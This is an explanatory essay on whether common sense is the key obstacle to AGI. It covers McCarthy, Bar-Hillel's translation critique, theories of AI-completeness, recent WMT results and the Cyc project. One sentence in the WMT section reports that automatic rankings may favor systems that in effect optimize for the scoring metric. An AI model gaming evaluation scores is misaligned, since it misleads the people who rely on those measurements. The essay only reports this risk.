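# Is commonsense knowledge the bottleneck to artificial general intelligence, and is social or compassionate intelligence needed too?

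## The claim about common sense and what it means

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about everyday objects, events and people without special study. Commonsense reasoning uses that knowledge to draw conclusions about ordinary situations, and children do it long before they can explain it. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006), a man carried a stack of magazines to a cabinet and, with his hands full, bumped into its closed doors while an 18-month-old watched. Children opened the doors for him, but they did so less often when he bumped into them while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet.

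A child who gets this right has to know a good deal, including that magazines do not pass through closed doors and that doors swing open, but not easily for someone with both arms full. The child also has to work out from how the man moves that he wants the magazines inside the cabinet in one case and on top of it in the other. Across all the tasks in the study, 84% of the helping came before the man had looked at the child or said what was wrong.

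Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have been trying to get machines to make inferences like this since the 1950s. Many came to think that common sense is the main obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. Older texts call this "human-level AI". Some also held that a machine with full human common sense would already be an AGI. Others think an AGI would also need compassion, social understanding or experience of the physical world. Who is right depends partly on what common sense covers, and people have meant different things by it.

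### What a seven-year-old knows

In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (2017), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, defines commonsense knowledge as roughly "what a typical seven year old knows about the world". This includes knowledge of time and space, physical objects and substances, plants and animals, people and how they deal with each other, and society at large. It excludes what children learn from books at school, and most specialized knowledge and conventions. For example, it includes the fact that people play cards for fun, but not the fact that a king beats a jack. Davis acknowledges that the line is not sharp, that the child he has in mind is modern, urban and middle-class, and that what a child knows varies with time and place.

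Davis's main example is a news story about the Mona Lisa, which vanished from the Louvre in August 1911, some time between a Sunday evening and a Tuesday morning. Any reader concludes that somebody stole it, although the passage Davis quotes never mentions a theft. The reader knows that paintings do not literally vanish or leave walls by themselves, that a museum can own a painting, and that the curators do not know where this one is and want it back.

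Commonsense knowledge includes naive physics, the everyday understanding of objects, space and movement, and folk psychology, the everyday understanding of what other people believe, want and intend. Most ordinary inferences require both, as the cabinet example did. *Automating Common Sense*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Davis, discusses a passage from Beatrix Potter in which Peter Rabbit eats nothing, says he would like to go home, and then drops half the onions. Five-year-olds follow this easily, and Davis lists quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans, needs and communication among the ideas they need to do so.

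Commonsense knowledge is so obvious that it sounds silly when written down. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. A robot waiter would need this kind of knowledge to avoid pouring wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, because its programmer probably won't have anticipated that situation.

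*Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) uses the term differently from Davis. It treats common sense as every animal's working grasp of its surroundings, which the animal can reason with. A crow copes very well with unfamiliar obstacles, but it does not know that museums own paintings. A claim about common sense can therefore easily be true under one definition and false under the other.

### The Advice Taker

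The idea that common sense is the key to AI goes back at least to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, who presented it at a conference in December 1958. The Historical Bibliography entry for his paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, notes that it may have been the first to propose the idea. The paper (McCarthy, 1959) describes a program he hoped to build, the Advice Taker. Users would give it facts as sentences in a formal logical language, and it would draw conclusions from them and carry out any that took the form of an instruction. Users could improve its behavior just by telling it things, much as they would tell a person, without knowing how it worked inside. McCarthy's definition of common sense came out of this design. A program has common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide ..." of what it already knows and what people tell it.

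His worked example was a man sitting at his desk at home who has to get to the airport. The program was supposed to conclude from a handful of premises about desks, homes, cars and driving that the man should walk to his car.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said in *Discussion of the Paper* that McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked why the traveller should not call a taxi or cancel the flight, since the right answer depends on the time, the distance, the speed of the car and thousands of other things. His main question was how a machine with millions of facts in its memory could pick out the few it needed as premises. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example only as a way to think about the reasoning involved. He said the small version already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be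 easy once somebody had solved them.

I think Bar-Hillel made the stronger case in this exchange, and McCarthy's later work supports him.

By 1990, McCarthy had made Bar-Hillel's question central to the problem. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1990) that in ordinary life the reasoner does not know which facts are relevant, and that unexpected obstacles may require knowledge that had seemed irrelevant.

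### The common sense informatic situation

A person or program is in what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation when its knowledge is partial, its concepts lack sharp boundaries, and nobody can know in advance which facts will matter. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006) gives the example of a woman at the butcher's counter. She remembers that her son likes steak and is flying in that afternoon, so she decides to check whether his plane is on time. To shop for dinner, she now needs to know how to get flight information from an airline.

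Most programs of McCarthy's day worked in what he called a bounded informatic situation, where a person had decided in advance what the program would take into account. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could represent diseases, symptoms and drugs but not earlier patients, so a doctor could not tell it that the last patient with the same symptoms had died. When a program like this leaves out something important, somebody has to redesign it. McCarthy thought a human-level machine would have to manage without an outside designer, as people do.

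Another of his examples shows why a longer list of facts would not fix this. An exam asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. McCarthy argues in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that nobody could set a limit in advance on the knowledge needed to grade the answers. The grader also has to draw conclusions that new information could overturn, which logicians call default or nonmonotonic reasoning.

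By 2006 McCarthy had revised his old definition of common sense and added a second, under which a program has common sense if it can act effectively in this situation and use the available information to achieve its goals. Meeting the second definition takes more than a store of facts. A program could know everything a seven-year-old knows and still fail if it did not retrieve the right fact when it needed it.

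McCarthy expected people to write commonsense knowledge down in logic. The most widely used AI systems today are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions and to reason. These models acquire facts about carrots and shirts without anyone entering them. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, often with a human score for comparison. Benchmarks usually leave out much of the difficulty McCarthy described, because whoever writes a question has already picked out the relevant facts and included them.

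### Three claims

Someone who calls common sense the key to AGI may be making any of three claims. The completeness claim is that any system that solves commonsense tasks at human level must be an AGI. (Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if only a system with human-level intelligence could solve it.) The necessity claim is that no system can be an AGI without common sense. The bottleneck claim is that the lack of common sense is what now delays AGI.

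A condition can be necessary, sufficient or a bottleneck without being either of the other two. For example, a restaurant needs running water, but water does not make a building a restaurant, and owners rarely have to wait for it because most buildings already have it. A Michelin star is enough to show that a place is a restaurant, but most restaurants never get one and owners don't wait for one before opening. If an owner has decided to cook on gas and the gas company is late, the gas line is the bottleneck, even though it does not make a building a restaurant and the owner could have chosen electric stoves.

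McCarthy made the necessity and bottleneck claims outright. He wrote in 2006 that without common sense, "no amount of computer power will give human level intelligence". The main obstacle, he said, was that nobody yet understood how to give common sense to a program. He had made much the same argument about the expert systems of the 1980s, which did impressive work in one specialty. He called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually did not recognize their own limits (McCarthy, 1989). He thought understanding common sense was the key problem facing AI.

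The claim that AGI needs common sense is close to empty on its simplest reading. An AGI matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, including commonsense ones, so it must have common sense. Bar-Hillel made this point in 1958, writing that if McCarthy meant only that a machine must have a human being's knowledge in order to behave like one, that was "surely not a very important remark". A more interesting version of the claim is that other abilities depend on common sense. Davis and Marcus hold that human-level performance in language, vision and robotics will require basic knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and people. That could turn out to be wrong if, for example, a machine translated as well as a professional but lacked the everyday knowledge that people bring to the job.

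The completeness claim depends on a further assumption, that whatever gives a machine a child's common sense would also let it learn the rest of what adults know. Without that assumption, a machine with exactly a seven-year-old's knowledge would not match adults at everything, since a seven-year-old cannot prepare a company's accounts. McCarthy seems to have believed something like this assumption. He thought that people learn science and law by fitting them into the common sense they already have, and that once programs had common sense, faster computers and better algorithms would directly make them more intelligent. Davis comes close to the same view in *Automating Common Sense*, where he writes that a complete theory of common sense would contain the "fundamental kernel" of a theory of human knowledge and intelligence. But a kernel is only part of such a theory, and a machine might handle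 everyday situations without anyone having a theory of how it does so. If common sense is something all animals have, the completeness claim is false, because a crow does not have human-level general intelligence.

Many people accept that common sense is necessary for AGI without claiming that it is sufficient. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, lists commonsense reasoning as one requirement of AGI, along with perception, sensorimotor control, understanding of context and analytical reasoning. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes twelve low-level requirements, with a test for each, and states that a system could pass all of them without being generally intelligent. *Towards A Litmus Test for Common Sense* (2025) makes a different claim, that common sense is a prerequisite for safe and trustworthy AI,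 which could be true even if AGI does not need it.

The bottleneck claim is the one that matters most for forecasts, but it can stop being true over time. McCarthy may have been right about the programs of 2006 but wrong about those of 2026. The claim can also be true of one way of building AI and not another. McCarthy was waiting for somebody to understand common sense well enough to write it down, but language models learned a large amount of it before anybody had done that.

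### Understanding people and caring about them

The opposing camp says that common sense is not enough. The AI researcher Cindy Mason argues that human-level AI also needs "compassionate intelligence", her term for decision-making that considers feelings and positive regard for oneself and others. Other researchers stress social intelligence, the ability to understand other people and act well among them. Still others hold that a machine needs experience of the physical world.

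Part of this disagreement is about what common sense includes. Davis's seven-year-old knows about people's psychology and their dealings with each other. McCarthy's 1990 account of common-sense knowledge includes facts about beliefs and desires, and one of his examples is a three-year-old who knows that a store clerk will take money for goods and will object if you leave without paying. By these definitions, common sense already includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, so someone who says that AGI needs both is counting theory of mind twice. If common sense means only knowledge of objects, space and time, theory of mind is an extra requirement.

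Compassion is harder to include in common sense. Warneken and Tomasello point out that helping requires both understanding what the other person is trying to do and wanting to help. Folk psychology supplies only the understanding. A machine could know exactly why the man at the cabinet is stuck and still not help him. Whether it would then fall short of AGI depends on whether the definition of AGI covers only what a system can do or also what it is inclined to do.

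Compassion may not be what moves the toddlers to help. In the study, 22 of the 24 children helped at least once, but *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* reports that children of about that age helped no more when the other person's need was greater. The paper suggests that a wish to interact with people may explain the helping. It also cites work in which infants helped far less when they had not first played a handing-over game with the experimenter. Useful social behavior may therefore start before concern for others does, which weakens the case for treating the cabinet example as proof that intelligence and compassion always occur together.

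The demand for physical experience also raises the problem of where to draw the boundary of common sense. By any definition, it is common sense that doors are solid, but there is disagreement over whether a machine can learn this from text or needs physical contact with doors. *Common Sense Is All You Need* counts interaction with an environment among the essentials, so it treats physical experience as part of what it takes to have common sense.

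## Machine translation and the idea of an AI-complete problem

Translation was one of the first tasks people tried to automate with computers. In July 1949 Warren Weaver sent some two hundred acquaintances a memorandum suggesting that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from the words around it. The memorandum did much to start the field, and ten years later research groups and their sponsors were hoping for fully automatic translation as good as a human professional's. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, called this a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future, because the machine would need common sense.

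### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel held that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the right meaning of "pen" in the following example. A small boy called John is looking for his toy box. He finds it, and the next sentence reads "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. A translator into French has to choose between them, because *plume* is right only for the writing instrument. Anyone who knows English picks the playpen without noticing the choice.

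Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. Neither the story nor the dictionaries that translation programs used included sizes. The conclusion is only a default, since the sentence could come from a fairy tale about an enormous pen, but readers assume ordinary circumstances unless they have a reason not to.

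Weaver's memorandum claimed that a machine could always tell which meaning of an ambiguous word was right if it looked at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of the intelligent readers an author writes for, but that Weaver had given no argument for extending it to computers. He illustrated the difficulty with two sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." A program that went by neighboring words would find "inkstand" near "pen" in both and choose *plume* both times, which is wrong for the second sentence.

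His colleagues usually answered that somebody should simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this was hopeless. Knowing the sizes of things resolves this example, but others depend on different facts, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. Even that would not be enough, because people know far more than anybody could list. If you know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, you also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. You work these facts out when you need them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for making one draw such inferences when a person would.

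Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often sentences like this occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they occur at all, anyone who promises human-quality translation needs a person, whom he called a post-editor, to check the output. He also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had already removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings remain, and the job looks nearly finished. He thought that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the rest, and that a few percent would never be done.

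By 1962 Bar-Hillel had hardened his view. He reported that he and a small but growing minority were now quite certain that autonomous translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. The machine translation researcher Anthony Oettinger came to agree with the main outlines of the critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the original hopes (Oettinger, 1963).

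Most of the argument holds up, since the right translation depends on facts that the text leaves out. The weak step, and the one Bar-Hillel spent the least time on, is his dismissal of the encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical". Like McCarthy, he assumed that people would have to enter the knowledge and devise the scheme for drawing inferences from it. Language models were built without people doing either, and they have since passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that require the same sort of knowledge as his playpen sentence. That sentence is now a poor test, because researchers have quoted it for more than sixty years and language models train on what they wrote.

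Bar-Hillel argued that good translation requires commonsense knowledge. People later took him to mean that a machine that translated well would also have human-level intelligence, but he did not claim this.

### "Just too hard"

That further step came with the term "AI-complete". Alex_Altair and Costanza R, in *AI-Complete*, credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining it by analogy with "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. It was in use by 1987, when Erik Mueller wrote in a doctoral thesis on daydreaming that daydreaming was another AI-complete problem, and that solving any one AI problem would solve all the others.

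NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes a long time. For example, fitting a school's exams into ten time slots so that no student has two at once can be very hard, but checking a finished timetable is easy. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be converted into it by a polynomial-time procedure, called a reduction. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

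People used "AI-complete" much more loosely. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives the usual definition in its entry *AI-complete*, then adds that such a problem is "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are seeing and using a language as well as a human does. According to the entry, every attempt at either had failed as of 1993 because of the amount of context and intelligence the task seemed to need.

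In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article that he revised several times in the 1990s, the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro calls an area AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He argues that language qualifies because people have put virtually all human knowledge into words, or could, and understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. A complete language system would therefore also be a complete intelligent system. In his view, learning qualifies because you could send the ultimate learning machine to school, and robotics qualifies because a robot must solve problems and learn in order to adapt to new circumstances. He counts vision too, "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough".

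Shapiro's argument about language adds one step to Bar-Hillel's, from having the knowledge to being generally intelligent. Shapiro does not defend that step, and a library contains most of what people know without being intelligent. The condition on vision shows how much the claim depends on where one draws the boundary of the task. Vision takes in a large part of human thought if interpreting a picture includes explaining why the people in it look embarrassed, but much less if it only means finding a way through a forest without hitting the trees, which deer can do.

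### Putting a person inside the computer

In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) sought a common measure of difficulty for AI problems. They added a person to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so that the machine could consult the person at any point during its ordinary computation.

The person serves as what theorists call an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question of a given type. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), restates their definitions. Write Σ* for the set of all strings of symbols. A language L is any subset of Σ*, and to decide L is to say whether a given string x belongs to it. In the simplest version the human H is just a set of languages, each of which the person can decide in one step:

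H ⊆ {Lᵢ | Lᵢ ⊆ Σ*}

One such language might contain every photograph, coded as a string, that shows a cat. More realistic versions attach to each language either a function fᵢ, where the person needs fᵢ(|x|) time to answer a question of length |x|, or a probability pᵢ that the answer is right. Another version attaches a measure of reward, because people do better when somebody pays them.

The difficulty of a problem is then a pair of quantities, the work left to the human and the work left to the machine. In the Turing test, for example, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. A program can pass by forwarding every message to the human inside it. If that human remembers the conversation, n messages take n consultations, and the machine copies n messages. If the human forgets everything between consultations, the machine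 must send the whole conversation each time, copying 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 messages in total. In both cases the human does all the thinking. By this measure, progress in AI means finding a method that leaves less work to the human.

The framework also lets researchers reduce one problem to another. If a machine could understand speech, it could also understand written text, because a text-to-speech program could read the text aloud to it. According to University of Illinois material on Amir's project, he wanted a theory of how the fundamental problems of AI relate to one another because research had broken problems into pieces and solved them separately.

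Yampolskiy made the analogy with NP-completeness explicit. His human oracle takes in a string and returns a string, and it can do anything that any human being can do, so it amounts to all human minds put together. (He also describes a version that returns the average person's answer.) An AI problem is one that this oracle can solve. A problem C is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. C is an AI problem.
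2. Some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into C.

A problem is AI-hard if an AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not any human can solve it. His example is programming, because somebody who could write any program on request could write one that passes the Turing test, but no human knows how to write some programs.

His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. Any problem a human can solve has an input and an output, so the judge can type the input as a question and expect the output as the reply. He then reduces the Turing test to question answering, since a device that answers questions as well as a human can supply the replies, as long as each question can include the earlier conversation. He also reduces question answering to speech understanding. Chess does not qualify as AI-complete, because a chess position holds too little information to encode an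 arbitrary question.

These proofs are short because their conclusions follow almost directly from the definitions. If the judge may ask anything a human can answer, the test includes every AI problem. The proof also requires the judge to expect the right answer, whereas a machine only has to seem human to pass the Turing test. Most people asked to interpret a brain scan would say that they had no idea, and a machine that said the same would pass. It's unsurprising that a test which may include any question is as hard as any question, whereas Richard Karp's list of 21 NP-complete problems (1972) was surprising because the problems looked so different from one another.

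### What an oracle for common sense could do

AI-completeness is harder to show for common sense. Yampolskiy lists commonsense knowledge, commonsense planning, machine translation and choosing between senses of a word as strong candidates, but acknowledges that nobody has explicitly shown that any of them is AI-complete. Common sense meets the first condition, because people can answer commonsense questions, so it is AI-complete if all other AI problems can be converted into commonsense ones.

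Suppose we have a device, C, that correctly answers any question an ordinary person could answer by common sense, and we want to write a program that uses C to pass a Turing test. The judge types, "My sister locked herself out again last night." The program can use C to find out whether the sister was probably annoyed, what people do when they are locked out, and whether "again" suggests that she is forgetful. But then the judge asks the program what it did at work today, and later comes back to a detail of the answer. The program needs an invented life that stays consistent for an hour. It also needs a way to decide which questions to ask C and how to turn the replies into conversation. C doesn't solve the problem of deciding what to ask, which Bar-Hillel raised against McCarthy in 1958.

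The program could simply send C the whole conversation and ask, "What would an ordinary person say next?" If that counts as a commonsense question, the reduction is valid and takes one line. But then "common sense" covers everything an ordinary person might say on any subject, and the completeness claim is true only by definition. If it does not count, the reduction still needs a program that nobody has written.

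Now suppose the job is a pharmacist's, and a customer asks whether she can take a new medicine with the ones she already has. C's common sense includes the facts that people forget pills, that they may be embarrassed to say how much they drink, and that "twice a day" does not mean twice in the same minute. It does not include which drugs interact. C could look that up in a reference book, but it would then have to work out what a technical paragraph implies for this customer, which ordinary people often can't do. If we built all of pharmacology into C, it might do the job, but this would show only that common sense plus pharmacology is enough for a pharmacist.

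Proving the completeness claim would require showing that, for every problem some person can solve, a polynomial-time program that does not itself contain the expertise can solve it by asking C commonsense questions. Nobody has proved this, and it is hard to see how anyone could while "commonsense question" has no exact definition. People who accept the claim rely instead on intuition, usually that expertise is the easy part.

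There was some evidence for that in the 1980s. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, pointed out that relatively simple programs could store and use expert knowledge while common sense remained "practically inscrutable", and inferred that experts differ from ordinary people much less than their status suggests. If a few hundred rules can capture a specialist's knowledge, then common sense is most of what is missing, and C would supply it. But Mallery also gave reasons to doubt this. The programs worked only in narrow, unchanging areas, and doctors checked a program's diagnosis before acting on it. A moderately complex program took about two years to build, partly because experts can't fully explain what they know, so the rules captured only the part they could put into words.

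Mastering one task may also help surprisingly little with another that seems similar. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* imagines an oracle that names the objects in any image without error. This would not make it trivial to follow an object through a video, because when one object passes behind another, correct labels for each frame still don't tell you which object is which afterwards. It is therefore optimistic to assume that an oracle for common sense would make a machine competent at pharmacy.

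### How well machines translate now

Claims about machine translation can at least be checked against events, because researchers have measured it every year for a long time. The main comparison is the general translation task at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The 2024 findings were subtitled "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet", where LLM stands for large language model.

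The 2025 task covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems. Kocmi and colleagues report that participants submitted 36 of the systems and the organizers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Human judges assessed half of the language pairs, and for most of these, professional annotators marked where each translation contained errors. The organizers looked for more complex source texts than before and gave the systems whole documents of several paragraphs. The move to harder texts is a sign of how good machine translation has become, since organizers would have little reason to seek them out if systems still failed on easy ones. It also means that scores from different years are not directly comparable.

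Human judges still matter because automatic scores can mislead. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favor systems that produce many candidate translations and use a scoring program to choose among them. Such a system can rank higher because it has, in effect, optimized for automatic scores.

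Machine translation is still weak on specialist vocabulary. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition to translate scientific texts from English into Turkish, in which systems had to find technical terms, correct their translations using experts' hints, and revise whole translations using a glossary. Bar-Hillel had reserved this last task, post-editing, for people. Models still fell well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

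Bar-Hillel also expected this problem. Translators of his day used a separate glossary for each field, and he noted that when a Russian word that almost always has one meaning in chemistry papers is used in another sense, the translation will be sensible but wrong. But the organizers designed the Turkish task to test terminology, so its result does not show that terminology now causes more errors than a lack of common sense does.

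Translation research is also expanding to smaller languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), which announces the 2026 round, adds translation from English into Kazakh, Belarusian, Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, among others. The last three have few speakers and little written text for a model to learn from. The organizers also began to include instructions on how to translate each text, as a client would.

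Bar-Hillel's strict standard was output that never needs a human check, and by that standard the question is not quite settled. Anyone publishing a scientific paper in Turkish would still be wise to pay for a check. But he was wrong to predict in 1962 that the quality of machine translation would never even approach that of a qualified translator.

### Did translation need general intelligence?

One explanation is that translation never required full intelligence. It would then resemble chess, which people also took for a sign of general intelligence until a machine got good at it by narrower means. The Turkish competition offers some support. A model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained specially for the task, beat OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.2 at post-editing with a glossary. If translation required full intelligence, the more general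 system should have won. But developers usually make such small models by giving extra training to a general language model, so the winner probably started out with a good deal of general knowledge, which weakens this evidence.

The rival explanation is that translation did need broad ability, and that the systems which now do it well have it. Many of the systems at WMT were language models that can also write essays and answer questions about chemistry. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues tested such models in 30 languages on translation, linguistic reasoning, summarizing across languages, open-ended writing and judging other models' output. The results varied substantially between tasks and between languages. Published AGI scores for language models that translate well also showed large gaps in 2025. This counts against translation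 being AI-complete, since a system that had solved an AI-complete problem should not have large gaps elsewhere. The models became good translators as a by-product of broad training on text, so general ability can produce good translation, but whether translation requires it remains open.

A perfect translator could be used to answer questions, even though it would only translate a question put to it directly. Take the sentence "The box would not go into the cupboard because it was too big." In French a box is feminine and a cupboard is masculine, so the translator has to write *elle* or *il* for "it", and the choice reveals which object was too big. With enough sentences like this, one could extract a great deal of common sense from a translator. One could also extract knowledge of chemistry, by choosing a sentence from a research paper in which "it" might refer to either of two compounds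 and only a chemist would know which.

Whether translation is AI-complete depends on how good the translation has to be. Translating any text on any subject without a mistake would require knowing what every specialist knows, so it is reasonable to call that AI-complete. No human translator meets that standard. Professionals turn down texts they don't understand, or ask the author. Matching them on the work they accept takes a lot of common sense and some specialist knowledge, but much less than the whole range of human ability. Language models came close to doing so while they still had obvious gaps elsewhere, so good machine translation does not show that AGI has arrived.

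## Cyc and the attempt to write common sense down

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing a universal encyclopedia for machines, a task Bar-Hillel had thought hopeless. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), aimed to have staff enter by hand, in a logical language, everything people take for granted about the world. Cyc started at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved in the 1990s to a company, Cycorp, which Lenat led until he died in 2023. *It Was Just Barely Doable*, an extract from a 2001 article by Clive Thompson, reports that Lenat expected the work to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and gave himself a 10 to 20 percent chance of success.

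Cyc has tested the bottleneck claim more directly than any other project. If the claim is right, giving a machine enough common sense should lead to progress toward general intelligence.

### Why a million frames might be enough

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) explained why they expected this to work. Edward Feigenbaum had helped invent expert systems, and the argument starts from one of them, Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to about 15 million, and rules for reading a mass spectrograph cut it to about 1.3 million. Adding rules of thumb for another kind of measurement left only one arrangement. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program's competence comes mainly from what it knows, and much less from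 clever search methods.

But expert systems were brittle, as McCarthy complained. They had no general knowledge or analogies to fall back on when they met an unfamiliar problem. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can draw on general knowledge, such as that it sometimes helps to switch a device off and on, or can use an analogy with plumbing and look for leaks.

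Lenat had also found that programs need knowledge to learn. His earlier systems AM and Eurisko made discoveries in mathematics and other fields but then stopped finding new ones, which he blamed on how little knowledge they started with. His solution was to write the initial knowledge by hand. Suppose that people can enter knowledge at a steady rate, and that a program learns faster by reading the more knowledge it already has. Entering knowledge by hand is faster until the program's learning rate catches up. After that, the program should learn by reading, and whatever it learns should make it read faster. When it has absorbed everything people know, it will have to do its own research.

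Much depends on where that point lies. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that fewer than a million frames, each a bundle of information about one concept, would bring a significant improvement. They estimated this in several ways. For example, an encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, and at 30 frames each that makes 900,000. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, supposed that people store four new items an hour from birth to adulthood, which makes 800,000 over 200,000 hours.

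They forecast that the hand-written stage would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Another decade of learning from text would then produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. On that schedule, counted from 1984, Cyc would have been learning from text by the mid-1990s and would have matched human knowledge by the mid-2000s. They said they were less confident in this timetable than in the rest of their argument.

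### From a wet horse to a conclusion

Lenat's staff went through encyclopedia and newspaper articles looking for what the writer had assumed the reader already knew. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. An employee would write down that horses have heads, generalize this to "animals have heads", and add that an animal normally has only one head, that it keeps the same one for life, and that two animals don't share one.

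Cyc's staff used general rules to avoid entering many specific ones. They would have needed on the order of a hundred million rules to state separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they entered the standard biological classification and added a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

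Lenat and Marcus also work through an inference. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc's language, CycL, can express the relevant background as logical statements, one of which is that people love their children:

∀x ∀y ((person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Other statements are that a daughter is a child, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It combines "a daughter is a child" with "people love their children" to get "people love their daughters", and applies that to this parent and this girl. After about six more steps, it derives both a statement and its negation,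 so it rejects the assumption and answers yes. These steps also serve as its explanation.

Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. Some parents don't love their children, and some happy people don't smile. Ordinary logic handles defaults badly because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows however many more you add. Suppose a program contains the rule that all birds fly and the fact that Tweety is a bird. It can prove that Tweety flies. If somebody then adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, the program can also prove that Tweety doesn't fly, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

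A default rule avoids this by including a condition. In the notation that the logician Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, the rule about birds is

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

which means that if x is a bird, and nothing rules out x's flying, one may conclude that x flies. When the program knows only that Tweety is a bird, the condition holds and the program draws the conclusion. When it learns that Tweety is a penguin, the condition fails and it withdraws the conclusion, though it still counts Tweety as a bird. Cindy Mason later built her compassionate agent, EM-2, on default reasoning too.

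Cyc handles conflicting defaults by collecting the arguments for and against each answer and usually preferring the more specific argument. If Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home. But if he lives in Vitoria, and Cyc contains the rule that most people there mainly speak Basque, Cyc favors the argument for Basque.

Defaults also help with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To predict the result of an action, a program needs facts about what the action leaves alone as well as what it changes. Carrying a cup to the kitchen changes where the cup is, but not its color or who owns the house. These facts don't follow from logic alone, so for 50 kinds of action and 200 properties, a programmer might have to write nearly 10,000 statements that an action leaves a property unchanged. A default that things stay as they are unless something changes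 them could replace these statements, but in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that a simple version can fail to settle what happens. In their example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The default allows the story in which the man dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait and the man lives, because each story breaks the default once. Researchers have since found ways to fix this, and Davis and Marcus count reasoning about actions among the well-understood parts of common sense, at least where one thing happens at a time, its effects are certain, and the program has every relevant fact.

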